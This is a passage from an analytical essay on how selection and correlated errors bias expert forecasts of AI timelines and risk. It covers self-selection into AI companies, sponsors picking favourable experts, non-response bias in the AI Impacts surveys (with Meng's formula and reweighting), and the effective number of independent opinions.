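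In practice, the influence on experts is rarely both known and equal. In the debating experiments, one side moved about twice as far as the other. If the shift varies from person to person, the variation adds to each forecast's error. For example, if honest forecasts have a standard deviation of five years and the shifts have one of three, the variance rises from 25 to 34, and each forecast loses about a quarter of its information. If the listener doesn't know the average shift, questioning more employees won't remove the error it causes, because they all share it.

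### How far selection moves a date

People usually choose an employer for reasons only loosely connected with their forecasts, such as temperament, a taste for new technology or the friends they made as students. Call the sum of these reasons a person's inclination to join, $Z$, and let $Y$ be how early their forecast is. Measure both in standard deviations from the average of all qualified people. If the correlation between them is $\rho$, then

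$$Y = \rho Z + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is everything else that affects the forecast. If the most inclined share $\alpha$ of people join, the average inclination among them is the height of the bell curve at the cutoff, $\varphi(c)$, divided by $\alpha$. Their forecasts are therefore early by

$$\text{shift} = \rho\,\frac{\varphi(c)}{\alpha}$$

The most inclined 10% are above a cutoff of 1.28 standard deviations, where the height of the normal curve is 0.1755. Dividing that height by 0.10 gives their average inclination, 1.755 standard deviations. If the correlation between inclination and early forecasts is 0.3, the group's forecasts are on average 0.3 × 1.755 = 0.53 standard deviations early.

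| Share who join | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.3 | Correlation 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| 10% | 0.18 | 0.53 | 1.05 |
| 1% | 0.27 | 0.80 | 1.60 |
| 0.1% | 0.34 | 1.01 | 2.02 |

The correlation matters much more than how exclusive the group is. Doubling the correlation doubles the shift, but narrowing the group from one person in ten to one in a hundred increases the shift by only about half.

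A listener can't detect this kind of selection by checking whether the staff disagree. In the example with a correlation of 0.3, forecasts inside the group still have 96% of the standard deviation of forecasts outside it. The company would have both pessimists and optimists, but its average forecast would still be half a standard deviation off.

If qualified people's forecasts have a standard deviation of ten years, a shift of 0.53 standard deviations is about five years. But forecasts of distant events are usually lopsided, with a long tail of people who expect to wait a century, so it is safer to work with the logarithm of the waiting time. If the typical forecast among qualified people is 20 years and the natural logarithms have a standard deviation of 0.8, the selected group's typical forecast is about 13 years. The correlation should also leave out any part of the inclination that comes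 from understanding AI better.

### The claim that the bias is decades long

*Selection bias from optimistic experts*, by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, is an older attempt to estimate the size of this shift. "Optimistic" here means expecting human-level AI soon. AI Impacts argues that people who start out with high hopes for AI are more likely to enter the field, and that those with the highest hopes go into artificial general intelligence (AGI), the attempt to build a machine with the full range of human abilities. The bias should affect forecasts based on personal judgment, but not those from an explicit procedure that others can check.

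The evidence is a collection of public predictions compiled for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in California. Judging by each group's median, AGI researchers expected human-level AI about two decades earlier than other AI researchers, who expected it several decades earlier than people outside the field. AI Impacts concludes that predictions of human-level AI are probably too early "by roughly decades".

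One step in the argument is that nearly all of a gap between a small selected group and everyone else must be bias in the small group. This is correct when the comparison group is everybody who didn't join. If a tenth of people join and their forecasts are early by some amount relative to the overall average, the other nine-tenths are late by a ninth of that amount, so the joiners account for 90% of the gap. But since 2000 the collection has 13 statements from AGI researchers, 16 from other AI researchers, six from futurists and six from others. Those six others chose to make public predictions about AI, so they are not a sample of the general population, and AI Impacts calls these groups small and ambiguous.

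Selection could produce a gap this large, but only if forecasts vary widely. If AGI researchers are the tenth of AI researchers most inclined to work on AGI, a 20-year gap between them and the rest means that their forecasts are 18 years earlier than the field's average. If the correlation between inclination and forecast is 0.3, forecasts within the field would need a standard deviation of about 34 years, which isn't absurd for a question that people have answered with everything from "soon" to "centuries". If the correlation is 0.6, a standard deviation of 17 years would be enough.

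The weakest step is the last one, where AI Impacts uses the full gaps as its estimate of the bias. It says itself that the bias is probably *at most* as large as the gaps, because expertise, wishful thinking and underestimating how long projects take could all explain part of them. "Up to decades" would be a fairer reading. A figure in years also shouldn't be carried over to another period. Selection shifts forecasts by a number of standard deviations, so when forecasts get closer together, the same selection produces fewer years of bias.

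AI Impacts also points out that sorting people into groups by their hopes biases an average only if some groups are heard more often than others. Of the surveys it had recorded, 80% targeted AI or AGI researchers. Visiting the company instead of drawing a name from the list introduces the same bias.

### Choosing the field you overrate

People can be too optimistic about their own field even without an optimistic temperament. *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)* (Van den Steen, 2004) shows that someone trying to pick the action most likely to succeed is more likely to pick one whose chances she has overestimated than one whose chances she has underestimated.

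For example, a student wants to work on whichever technology will transform the world first, and she is considering AI, fusion power and three others. Each is actually 20 years away. Her estimates are right on average but have a standard deviation of five years, and she chooses the field with the earliest estimate. The earliest of five such estimates is, on average, 1.16 standard deviations too early, so she believes her field is about 14 years from success. Some of her classmates made different errors and believe the same about fusion. Nobody has misled anyone, but the people in each field expect it to succeed about six years too early.

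Santos-Pinto and Sobel (2005), in *A Model of Positive Self-Image in Subjective Assessments*, explain that the excess optimism in Van den Steen's model grows when beliefs vary more and when there are more options. In the student's case, ten fields instead of five would raise the error from about six years to almost eight.

The result depends on people having different prior beliefs. If everyone had started from the same beliefs and knew it, the student would treat part of her unusually high hopes for one field as luck and lower them. Van den Steen's agents each trust their own starting point, so they don't make this correction, and each thinks the others overrate their choice. The result applies to AI staff only to the extent that they chose their career by asking which field would succeed first. Choosing by salary, talent or where their friends went would weaken the effect.

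The student's mistake leaves a trace that a survey could look for. She is too early about AI, but on average about a year and a half too late about each field she turned down. A person who is simply hopeful about technology would be early about all of them. So if AI researchers give short dates for AI and ordinary dates for fusion, while fusion researchers do the reverse, that would point to Van den Steen's mechanism. (It could also mean that each group knows its own subject best, so the survey would need a field whose dates have already come due.)

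Van den Steen's setup also implies that people blame failure on outside events, credit success to their own choice, and overestimate how precise their estimates are. Van den Steen (2010) later added in *Overconfidence by Bayesian Rational Agents* that people give too much weight to information whose precision they overestimate, and that this overconfidence tends to grow as they get more data. A listener who weights experts by how sure they sound would therefore give more weight to the overconfident ones.

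Asking experts how good they are doesn't help either. In Santos-Pinto and Sobel's model, people improve the skills they think matter, then judge everyone by that standard. City drivers, for example, practice parking and rate themselves highly for it. Similarly, if an engineer thinks AI progress depends on engineering and an economist thinks it depends on how fast firms adopt new tools, each will rate themselves above the other. Both could be sincere, and a survey would gain little by giving more weight to people who call themselves well informed.

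### When a sponsor picks the expert

A sponsor can select experts more thoroughly than they select themselves, because it can choose them for their opinions. If the opinions of ten sincere experts follow a bell curve, the one most favorable to the sponsor will be, on average, about 1.5 standard deviations more favorable than the mean. A company that wants to tell a parliamentary committee that powerful AI is far off only has to find an expert who already thinks so.

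Gelbach (2014), in *Expert Mining and Required Disclosure*, shows how hiring several experts and presenting only a favorable one can weaken evidence in American courts. He assumes that each expert honestly reports one test for soil contamination, which gives a false alarm on clean soil 5% of the time. If the soil is clean, a plaintiff trying to show contamination has a 5% chance of a helpful result from one expert, 54% from fifteen and 99% from a hundred. If the soil is contaminated and the test misses contamination a quarter of the time, a defendant has a 58% chance of at least one clean result from three experts and 94% from ten. When enough money is at stake, each side keeps hiring until it gets a favorable result, so the two experts the jury sees provide no information about whether the soil is contaminated.

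A sponsor who needs a believer and is willing to ask up to five of the 1,000 qualified people will find one 99% of the time if the forecast is correct and 92% of the time if it is wrong. That believer's opinion has a likelihood ratio of 1.07, about the same as the opinion of a believing employee of the first company, which believers were ten times as likely as doubters to join. If the sponsor is willing to ask ten people, the ratio falls to 1.006. But if the listener learns that the believer was the fifth person asked and that the first four were doubters, the five opinions together have a ratio of 0.30, which is fairly strong evidence against the forecast.

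American rules mostly hide how many experts a party consulted. Parties must name the experts who will testify, but the other side can find out almost nothing about those who won't. The judge Richard Posner proposed making lawyers disclose every expert they had approached. Gelbach supports disclosure but shows that it wouldn't stop parties from shopping for a favorable expert. Suppose a test flags clean soil as contaminated 5% of the time and misses contamination 20% of the time, and the jury starts out thinking that contamination is as likely as not. If one expert finds contamination and another doesn't, a miss is more likely than a false alarm, and the jury should put the chance that the soil is clean at 23%. A plaintiff whose first expert found no contamination may therefore want to hire a second, even though she has to reveal both.

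Excluding every expert after the first would stop parties from shopping for a favorable opinion, but it would also discard evidence, since a jury that knows about all the opinions decides better with more of them. A party may also have an innocent reason to replace an expert, such as a badly written report. Gelbach leaves open which rule is best.

Disclosing which experts a sponsor consulted works worst for the kind of opinion that matters in debates about AI. Gelbach points out that experts in antitrust cases differ in good faith about which economic models to use, and that a party can read their published views before hiring anyone. The party can therefore choose from a hundred experts and have only one to disclose. A company looking for a witness on AI timelines can do the same with blog posts and interviews. A listener should therefore ask how many people the sponsor could have chosen,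 even if it contacted only one.

Another law professor, Christopher Robertson, treats expert mining as one part of a broader problem of expert bias and proposes blinding. An intermediary would pick the expert from a pool, so the sponsor couldn't choose an expert for their opinion. The expert wouldn't know which side was paying, so they couldn't favor it. The intermediary would also report how many blinded experts the sponsor had asked for, since otherwise the sponsor could keep asking until one suited it.

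### When the best of ten is better than one at random

An expert whom a sponsor picked is not always worth less than a random one. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021) prove this in *Strategic Sample Selection*, where they compare a random observation with the highest of $k$ observations, for a listener who knows $k$ and corrects for it.

If a sponsor presents the most favorable of ten opinions and it is lukewarm, the listener learns that the other nine are even less favorable. Whether this information makes up for the distortion from selection depends on the errors experts make, especially how often they make very large ones in the sponsor's direction. The table gives the average error of the most favorable opinion, measured from the average opinion, and the spread that remains after the listener subtracts that average error. Both are in standard deviations of a single random opinion.

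| Opinions the sponsor chose from | Bell curve: average error | Bell curve: remaining spread | Long tail (exponential): average error | Long tail (exponential): remaining spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 1.12 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.59 | 1.93 | 1.24 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.43 | 4.19 | 1.28 |

If a sponsor picks the most favorable of ten opinions with bell-curve errors, the pick is biased by 1.54 standard deviations on average. A listener who subtracts that bias has an estimate with a spread of 0.59 standard deviations, which is as precise as the average of almost three random opinions. The estimate is this precise because the extreme values of a bell curve bunch together, so the maximum is quite predictable. Exponential errors have a longer tail on the sponsor's side, so their extreme values are scattered, and the corrected pick is less precise than one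 random opinion. The Gumbel distribution falls between these two cases, and picking the highest opinion shifts its errors up by a fixed amount without changing their spread.

The good case is unreliable because the listener has to know how many opinions the sponsor chose from. If she assumes five and the true number is twenty, she subtracts 1.16 when she should subtract 1.87, and the error of 0.7 is larger than her gain from the smaller spread. Di Tillio and colleagues note that slight uncertainty about the number does little harm but greater uncertainty tends to hurt, and they leave the general case unsolved. A listener who doesn't suspect selection can sometimes break even when the sponsor chose from two, but as the number grows she ends up accepting whatever the sponsor wants.

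The tail of the error curve also has to be thin, and nobody can establish that from a few dozen experts. Di Tillio and colleagues show that two error curves can be arbitrarily close to each other and still lead to opposite conclusions about very heavy selection. For AI timelines, there is also a problem with the proofs for bell-curve errors, which assume that the whole curve moves when the truth moves. A forecast can't be earlier than today. If a sponsor searches a thousand experts for the shortest timeline, it will probably find someone who expects powerful AI next year, whether powerful AI is five years away or fifty.

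It also matters whether the sponsor picks the highest of ten opinions or accepts only those that clear a fixed bar, like the company that hired only people with dates before 2035. Di Tillio and colleagues prove that when errors follow a bell curve, raising a fixed bar always leaves the listener worse off, while choosing the highest from a larger number of opinions leaves her better off. An AI company that recruits people because they believe powerful AI is coming soon is probably closer to using a fixed bar, since it wants people who accept a particular claim and would want the same people even if most experts had rejected it.

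An expert chosen by two opposed sponsors can be more accurate than one chosen at random. In many trials, the lawyers on each side may strike jurors they dislike. Di Tillio and colleagues consider a judge who will rely on a single juror's opinion. If there are three jurors and each side strikes the one least favorable to it, the median juror remains. With bell-curve errors, that juror's opinion has a spread of 0.67, against 1 for a random person, and there is no bias to subtract. A committee could similarly let an AI company and its critics each remove names from a list of possible witnesses.

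### When the sponsor also pays for the research

A sponsor that picks researchers to fund affects what everyone else reads, while one that picks an expert for a hearing affects a single opinion. In Holman and Bruner's account of the heart drugs, measuring success by whether the heartbeat became regular started as the preference of some researchers, and by the mid-1980s people without industry money were using it too. A listener who discounted only the funded cardiologists would still have trusted unfunded ones who had learned the same method.

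Holman and Bruner simulated how this happens. The company's drug succeeds 45% of the time and the alternative 50%, but each researcher's method makes each option look somewhat better or worse than it is. The company funds anyone whose method makes the drug look at least three percentage points better than its true rate. If the methods' errors have a standard deviation of five points, about 27% of researchers qualify. Researchers begin with 50 to 100 trials per round, and the largest grant adds 100 more, which typically more than doubles the number they run. Colleagues learn from all of these trials, and a newcomer's chance of copying a given researcher's method is proportional to the number of trials that researcher runs.

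A sponsor can select experts who already agree with it without hiring anyone dishonest, because good universities produce scientists with a range of honest views. Industry scientists sometimes argue that suspicion of them makes no sense because they come from the same universities, laboratories and mentors as everyone else. Holman and Bruner quote three who call it "completely irrational". Their argument would be a fair reply to the claim that companies attract dishonest people, but it doesn't rule out selection by a sponsor.

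Public money does not automatically solve the problem. Holman and Bruner added an independent agency to their model that funds the most productive researchers, whoever paid for their earlier work. This made things worse, because industry grants had helped the researchers the company favored become productive, and the agency then gave them more funding. They contrast this with an agency that ignores industry-funded trials when it judges a researcher's record.

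Sponsors can also filter results after the research is done. In *Industry Influencing Collective Scientific Reasoning*, Schöppl simulates networks of scientists who exchange arguments while an industry either directs research towards uninformative experiments or passes on only the misleading results of its private research. In the second case, every result that reaches the scientists is genuine. Schöppl concludes that industry influence remains a plausible threat to the scientists' collective judgment even under highly optimistic assumptions.

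## Measuring selection in surveys of AI experts

All the formulas for selection depend on how strongly people's views affect whether a listener hears from them, a number outsiders rarely have. Surveys are the best source for it, because a surveyor who starts from a list knows who didn't answer and can sometimes learn something about them. Researchers have polled one another about machine intelligence since at least 1973, when the British computer scientist Donald Michie published a poll of people in the field, but most of the evidence on selection comes from a series of surveys that began in 2016.

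### From entering the field to being quoted

Selection can filter out opinions about AI when people choose a field, when a surveyor decides whom to invite, when invitees decide whether to answer, and when someone chooses whom to quote.

A survey of AI researchers can't measure selection into AI research, because everyone surveyed has already entered the field. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field. It relies on AI Impacts for this claim, so it shouldn't count as independent evidence. AI Impacts' estimate of a bias of "roughly decades" has the weaknesses described above.

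Surveyors choose whom to invite in different ways. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, gave a short questionnaire to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. AI Impacts writes to every author it can reach from leading venues. It used two conferences in 2022 and has used six conferences and journals since 2023. Anyone can check who belongs on these author lists, and people aren't included for having views about the future.

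The list does miss people who don't publish. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports on the latest round and appeared in September 2026, but the answers date from December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article about the report, AI Impacts thinks staff of the leading AI companies are probably under-represented because those companies publish less and less in the six venues.

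The shortage of lab staff probably makes the survey's forecasts later than those of AI researchers as a whole. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers and found the academics more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at leading labs. The shortage is a defect if the survey is meant to show what all AI researchers think, but it helps when the survey serves as a comparison group for company staff, because the respondents are closer to being outsiders who know the subject.

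The Palisade interviews show how choosing which experts to quote can skew the opinions reported. SMARTmania reports that Palisade filmed 22 interviews and had published 12, and that members of safety teams are over-represented in them. Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of human extinction at about one half, and Neel Nanda puts it at 10% or more. Nanda's minimum equals the median answer in the 2024 survey, which asked a broader question that also counted a permanent and severe loss of human power.

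An audience that chooses to attend an event can differ even more from the average researcher. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at Harvard University with a question adapted from one AI Impacts asked researchers in 2023. The audience's median answer before the event was in the 40% to 60% band, while the researchers' median had been 5%. Some of the difference comes from changes to the wording, the use of bands instead of free numbers, and two years of progress in AI, but people who spend an evening on the subject are also more likely to worry about it.

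### How AI Impacts tries to get the indifferent to answer

In October 2023 AI Impacts wrote to 20,066 addresses, of which 1,607 failed. It received 2,778 responses, or 15% of the working addresses. Portfolio reports 19,874 invitations and 2,052 responses for 2024, a rate of 10%. AI Impacts then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580 responses.

People with strong opinions will answer a survey without being paid, so the methods for reducing selection are mostly meant to get everyone else to respond. For its 2023 survey, AI Impacts sent an invitation that gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. It also announced the survey in advance, sent many reminders and paid about $50 per response, as a gift card, prepaid card or charity donation. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace explains these choices and replies to critics.

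The vague invitation reduces selection bias more for answers about risk than for answers about dates. Researchers can tell from it that the survey will ask how fast AI will progress, but not that it will ask about extinction. Those who think powerful AI is close, and enjoy saying so, therefore have more reason to open it than those who think the whole question is silly.

About 95% of those who answered any question reached the final page, and on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it. Grace works out the worst case for the questions on extinction, in which the 5% who left early were the 5% least worried. The true median would then be the answer now at about the 47.5th percentile, which is still 5%.

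The same method doesn't help with the people who never started the survey, because they are 85% of those contacted. If all of them thought the risk was zero, the true median would be zero. The evidence about them therefore has to be indirect.

AI Impacts looked up public details of many people who hadn't answered and compared response rates between groups. Women, about a tenth of the people invited, answered at 66% of the overall rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes in either direction. People with a first degree from Asia answered at 84% of the overall rate. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that this group expected *high-level machine intelligence* 11 years earlier than everyone else, and defines the term as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The Asian-educated group also gave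 higher estimates of risk. Under-representing this group therefore makes the survey's forecasts later and its risk estimates lower, while critics usually suspect the opposite bias.

Grace puts most weight on another test, which uses a question about how much thought respondents had given to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Those who answered "a little" or "very little" had at most talked about it a few times, so concern about AI risk probably didn't lead them to take the survey. Their median estimate of the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment was 5%, the same as for all respondents.

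This is good evidence that a bloc of worried activists did not produce the median, but it has two limits. First, people answer in round numbers, so two groups with quite different opinions can have the same median. For example, the median is 5% in a group where 30% say less than 5%, 45% say exactly 5% and 25% say more. It is also 5% in a group where those shares are 45%, 45% and 10%. Comparing the full spread of answers would be a stricter test.

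The test also relies on people who have hardly considered the question, so it provides little evidence about whether the risk is 5%. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a smaller survey, found that many skilled machine learning researchers have had limited exposure to the main concepts of AI safety.

### The critics and Grace's replies

Much of the criticism concerns the response rate. In a forum discussion of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, one critic argued that a rate below about 70% generally raises concerns about non-response bias, and that at the survey's 15% nobody can rule it out. The critic thought respondents probably earn less than non-respondents, and so are younger and more often in academia, and are more likely to know AI Impacts' earlier surveys. Another participant replied that the low rate didn't seriously undermine the main conclusions.

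Grace answers that a 15% response rate is normal or high. She cites an analysis by Hamilton (2003) of 199 surveys, in which the median rate was 26% and surveys sent to more than 20,000 people could expect about 10%. A 2025 survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues, 50% larger than hers, had a rate of 4%. These comparisons show that AI Impacts did its work competently, but not that the bias is small, because other surveys with low response rates may be biased too.

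Her replies about particular groups are stronger because they include numbers. AI safety researchers are probably more likely to answer, and some wrote in to check that their colleagues had received an invitation. But only 10.3% of respondents said they had given the subject "a great deal" of thought, and that group should include nearly all the safety researchers. Even if everyone in that group gave the highest answers, removing them would move the median only to about the 45th percentile of the original answers.

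At the other extreme, some researchers refuse because they dislike the survey or its premises. Grace mentions a tiny informal poll that suggested this might explain a tenth of refusals, though she thinks that unlikely. If it did, these people would be about 8.5% of everyone contacted. If they all thought the risk was zero, the true median would again be near the 45th percentile of the answers she has.

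Critics also suspect that researchers recognise AI Impacts and its links to the AI safety community. Grace replies that invitations with different logos and affiliations got similar response rates. The survey expanded from two venues to six in 2023, which brought in many people who had never seen it, and the answers on extinction stayed similar. People working in industry and people educated in the United States should be the most likely to recognise the project, but the median answer was at least 5% in every group she checked.

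She answers the charge that the survey is slanted to please its funders by saying that money for this work has been easy to find and that much of it goes to paying respondents. She argues that it would be odd to spend $100,000 on reducing bias and then put the bias back. This is a fair reply to an accusation of deliberate slanting, but it doesn't address the possibility that people who have spent ten years on AI risk ask the questions that seem natural to them. The best protection against that is that AI Impacts has kept almost the same questions since 2016 and reports how much the wording matters.

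The wording of the questions strongly affects the forecasts. In 2023 half of the respondents gave the year by which high-level machine intelligence had a 50% chance of existing, and the other half gave probabilities for fixed years. The combined forecast was 17 years away in the first format and 34 in the second. AI Impacts assigned the formats at random, so selection can't explain the difference. When it asked about automating all *occupations* instead of all *tasks*, the date for a 50% chance was 2116 instead of 2047, and in 2024 it was 2098 instead of 2042.

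Question wording may also explain a result that critics could cite against the survey. Portfolio mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. A researcher can think there is a 10% chance of catastrophe and still be more worried about something else.

None of these replies deals with the case where no group boycotts or floods the survey, but everyone is slightly more likely to answer the more they expect from AI. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, asked in the forum discussion how large the bias could be. The statistician Xiao-Li Meng published a formula in 2018 that gives a way to work it out.

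### Meng's formula

Suppose a list has $N$ people and a share $f$ of them answer. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of opinion across the whole list, and let $\rho$ be the correlation, across the whole list, between a person's opinion and whether they answer (1 if they do, 0 if not). Then

$$\text{average of those who answered} - \text{average of all} = \rho\,\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}\;\sigma$$

This formula is an identity, so it holds whether or not opinions are normally distributed or experts answer honestly. The covariance between answering and opinion is $f$ times the gap on the left. Dividing that covariance by the standard deviations of answering, $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$, and of opinion, $\sigma$, gives $\rho$, and rearranging gives the formula.

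The number of answers doesn't appear in it except through the share $f$. A random sample of $m$ people typically misses the true average by $\sigma/\sqrt{m}$, so a larger random sample is a better one. When people select themselves, the error stays the same however long the list is, provided that $f$ and $\rho$ do. Setting the two errors equal shows how many random answers a self-selected survey is worth:

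$$m = \frac{f}{1-f}\times\frac{1}{\rho^2}$$

In a 2023 survey of AI experts, 2,778 of about 20,000 people responded, so the response rate $f$ is about 0.14. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between whether people respond and the answer they would give. If $\rho$ is 0.05, the 2,778 answers carry about as much information as a random sample of 65. If $\rho$ is 0.01, they carry about as much as a random sample of 1,600.

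A correlation of 0.05 between holding a view and answering a survey can bias the result by more than the margin of error. Suppose that half of all AI researchers expect high-level machine intelligence before 2045. A correlation of 0.05 would mean that 15.6% of that half answer the survey, against 12.1% of the other half. The survey would then report that 56% hold this view. An ordinary margin of error for 2,778 answers would be about two points either way, so it would exclude the true figure of 50%.

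The table gives the error for several response rates if $\rho$ is 0.05 in each case, which nobody knows.

| Survey | Share who answered | Error, in standard deviations of opinion | Worth this many random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Donovan and colleagues, 2025 | 4% | 0.24 | 17 |
| AI Impacts, 2024 | 10% | 0.15 | 44 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 14% | 0.12 | 65 |
| Anthropic's staff poll, 2026 | 25% | 0.09 | 130 |
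| A survey that met the critic's standard | 70% | 0.03 | 930 |

The critic is right that the response rate matters, but the error shrinks gradually as the rate rises, with no threshold at 70%. A survey with a 14% response rate and a $\rho$ of 0.01 is more accurate than one with a 70% rate and a $\rho$ of 0.05.

The group comparisons help with guessing $\rho$. Women answered at about two-thirds of the overall rate and were a tenth of the list, which produces a correlation of about 0.05 between gender and answering. Gender is only loosely related to opinion, and if that correlation is 0.2, gender alone adds only 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01 to $\rho$. For $\rho$ to reach 0.05, people's opinions would have to affect whether they answer about as strongly as gender does. That is possible, but AI Impacts' precautions make it less likely for opinions about risk. It is more plausible for opinions about dates,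 which the invitation does hint at.

Even then, if researchers' forecasts have a standard deviation of 30 years, an error of 0.12 standard deviations would shift the forecast by less than four years. The difference between the two question formats was 17 years, so selection at the answering stage is probably not the survey's largest problem. The error is also smaller than the half standard deviation that moderate selection into the field could produce.

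Changes between surveys are more reliable than any single result, because a steady bias cancels out. The expected date moved from 2047 to 2042 between the 2023 and 2024 surveys, while the response rate fell. If $\rho$ stayed at 0.05, the lower response rate would add only about 0.02 standard deviations to the error, or less than a year. The comparison would be misleading if $\rho$ changed, for instance if publicity about the earlier results led more people who agreed with them to respond.

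The formula also quantifies an earlier claim about Anthropic's poll, in which 91% of staff who answered expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. If the true share among all staff were 39%, as it is among the public, $\rho$ would have to be about 0.6, and staff who expected the discovery would have to be about 16 times as likely to answer as staff who didn't.

### Why reweighting may not help

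Pollsters usually correct for non-response by *reweighting*. If women are 10% of the people on the list but 6.6% of those who answered, each woman's answer counts about one and a half times and each man's slightly less than once, so that the weighted sample has the same share of women as the list.

For the AI Impacts survey, the correction would be small. Suppose that 40% of the people invited had taken their first degree in Asia. If they responded at 84% of the overall rate, they would be about 34% of those who answered. Raising their share back to 40% would bring the average forecast forward by about eight months, because their forecast is 11 years earlier than that of the other respondents.

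Reweighting works if, within each group, the people who answered think like the people who didn't. In an invented example, 60% of 1,000 company researchers and 30% of 1,000 academics expect AI to do most jobs within five years, so the true share across both groups is 45%.

| | Academics answer twice as often as company researchers, whatever they think | Believers answer twice as often as doubters, wherever they work |
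|---|---|---|
| Response rate, company researchers | 10% | 16% |
| Response rate, academics | 20% | 13% |
| Believers among those who answered | 40% | 62% |
| After reweighting by workplace | 45% | 61% |
| True share | 45% | 45% |

Reweighting gives exactly the right result when workplace determines who answers, but removes about one point of a 17-point error when opinion does. Adding more traits, such as age and country, would help only as far as those traits predict opinion.

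The response rates are also closer together in the column where reweighting fails. A surveyor who saw 16% and 13% might conclude that the groups had answered at similar rates and that little was wrong. AI Impacts' comparison of groups can therefore find bias related to gender or education, but it could miss bias related directly to opinion. There is one reassuring detail. If believers answered much more often, groups with more believers should answer more often too, and the Asian-educated researchers, who expect powerful AI sooner, answered less often. (They may have had other reasons, such as language.)

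A surveyor who suspects selection on opinion can instead ask how strong it would have to be to change a conclusion. If a share $s$ of those who answered hold a view and the true share is $t$, then people with the view must have been

$$\frac{s/(1-s)}{t/(1-t)}$$

times as likely to answer as people without it. In the 2024 survey, Portfolio reports, 51% of 1,489 researchers gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or a comparable loss of human power. For the true share to be a third, those researchers would have to be twice as likely to answer as the rest. For it to be a quarter, they would have to be three times as likely. Men were about 1.6 times as likely to answer as women in 2023, so a factor of two isn't absurd, but three would be surprising after a vague invitation and a $50 payment.

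The median is much more sensitive to who answers. It rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, but only 51% of the 2024 answers were 10% or above. If the more worried researchers were just 5% more likely to answer, the true median would be below 10%. It is safer to say that somewhere between a third and a half of AI researchers give it at least 10% than to say that the median doubled.

### Reaching the people who did not answer

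The direct way to measure $\rho$ is to find out what nonrespondents think. Müller and Bostrom followed up a small number of people who hadn't answered their questionnaire, but a follow-up that small can reveal only a very large bias. If $\rho$ was 0.05 in the 2023 survey, respondents differed from nonrespondents by about 0.14 standard deviations. To detect that difference, a surveyor would need opinions from roughly 190 people who had ignored the first invitation and all the reminders.

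A critic in the forum discussion proposed paying a smaller random sample more. The roughly $100,000 that AI Impacts spent on payments in 2023 would cover offers of $500 each to 200 researchers picked at random from the list. If 70% accepted and $\rho$ was 0.05, their 140 answers would be as accurate as about 120 random ones, counting both sampling error and the remaining selection. The full survey's 2,778 answers would be as accurate as 65. If $\rho$ was 0.01, the full survey would be far more accurate. The two designs are equally accurate at a $\rho$ of about 0.03, and the small survey is more accurate if selection is stronger than that. Running both at once would give an estimate of $\rho$.

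Surveyors can also question the same people again. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey of 296 researchers from two leading machine learning conferences, which recontacted people who had answered AI Impacts' questions in 2016. A change in who answered can't explain a difference between two forecasts from the same person. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel repeatedly asks a panel of invited experts about AI. In a standing panel, the organisers' choice of whom to invite replaces some of the selection by respondents. Meng's formula is hard to apply to such a panel because $f$ has no clear value unless the experts come from a defined list.

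The panel is still useful for comparing kinds of selection. According to Portfolio, the panel's median expert expects far less progress than the heads of the leading AI labs, while the public expected less than the experts did in 71% of the forecasts. The panel's members also disagree. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that a quarter of them see an 81% chance that by 2040 AI will solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, while another quarter see a 30% chance. An organiser could therefore move the panel's median a long way by inviting somewhat more people from one end.

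Respondents can also estimate the views of people who didn't answer. If the people who answer a survey give a median of 2035 but guess that a typical colleague would say 2050, the survey has probably attracted people who expect AI early. These guesses can be wrong, since people overestimate how many others agree with them and hear most from colleagues who talk a lot. Grace and colleagues asked 671 respondents how far they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when high-level machine intelligence would arrive, and 44% said "not much", 46% "a moderate amount" and 10% "a lot". The question didn't ask in which direction, so we can't tell whether respondents thought their own dates were earlier or later than their colleagues'. The next survey could ask this with one more line.

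## Counting how many independent opinions a group contains

Even if every researcher at an AI company answered a survey honestly, counting each answer as an independent opinion would overstate the evidence, because people who work together tend to make the same mistakes. Averaging their forecasts cancels out individual mistakes but not shared ones.

Let $n$ people forecast the same date. Each forecast has an error with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the errors of any two people have a correlation of $r$. The variance of the average error is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by $n^2$:

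$$\frac{1}{n^2}\big[n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)r\sigma^2\big] = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\big[1+(n-1)r\big]$$

The average of $m$ independent forecasts has a variance of $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of opinions:

$$m = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

As $n$ grows, $m$ gets closer to $1/r$ but never exceeds it. With a correlation of 0.2, a thousand people count as about five, because a fifth of the variance in each person's error is shared by everyone and averaging can only remove the other four-fifths.

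| People | Correlation 0.05 | Correlation 0.2 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
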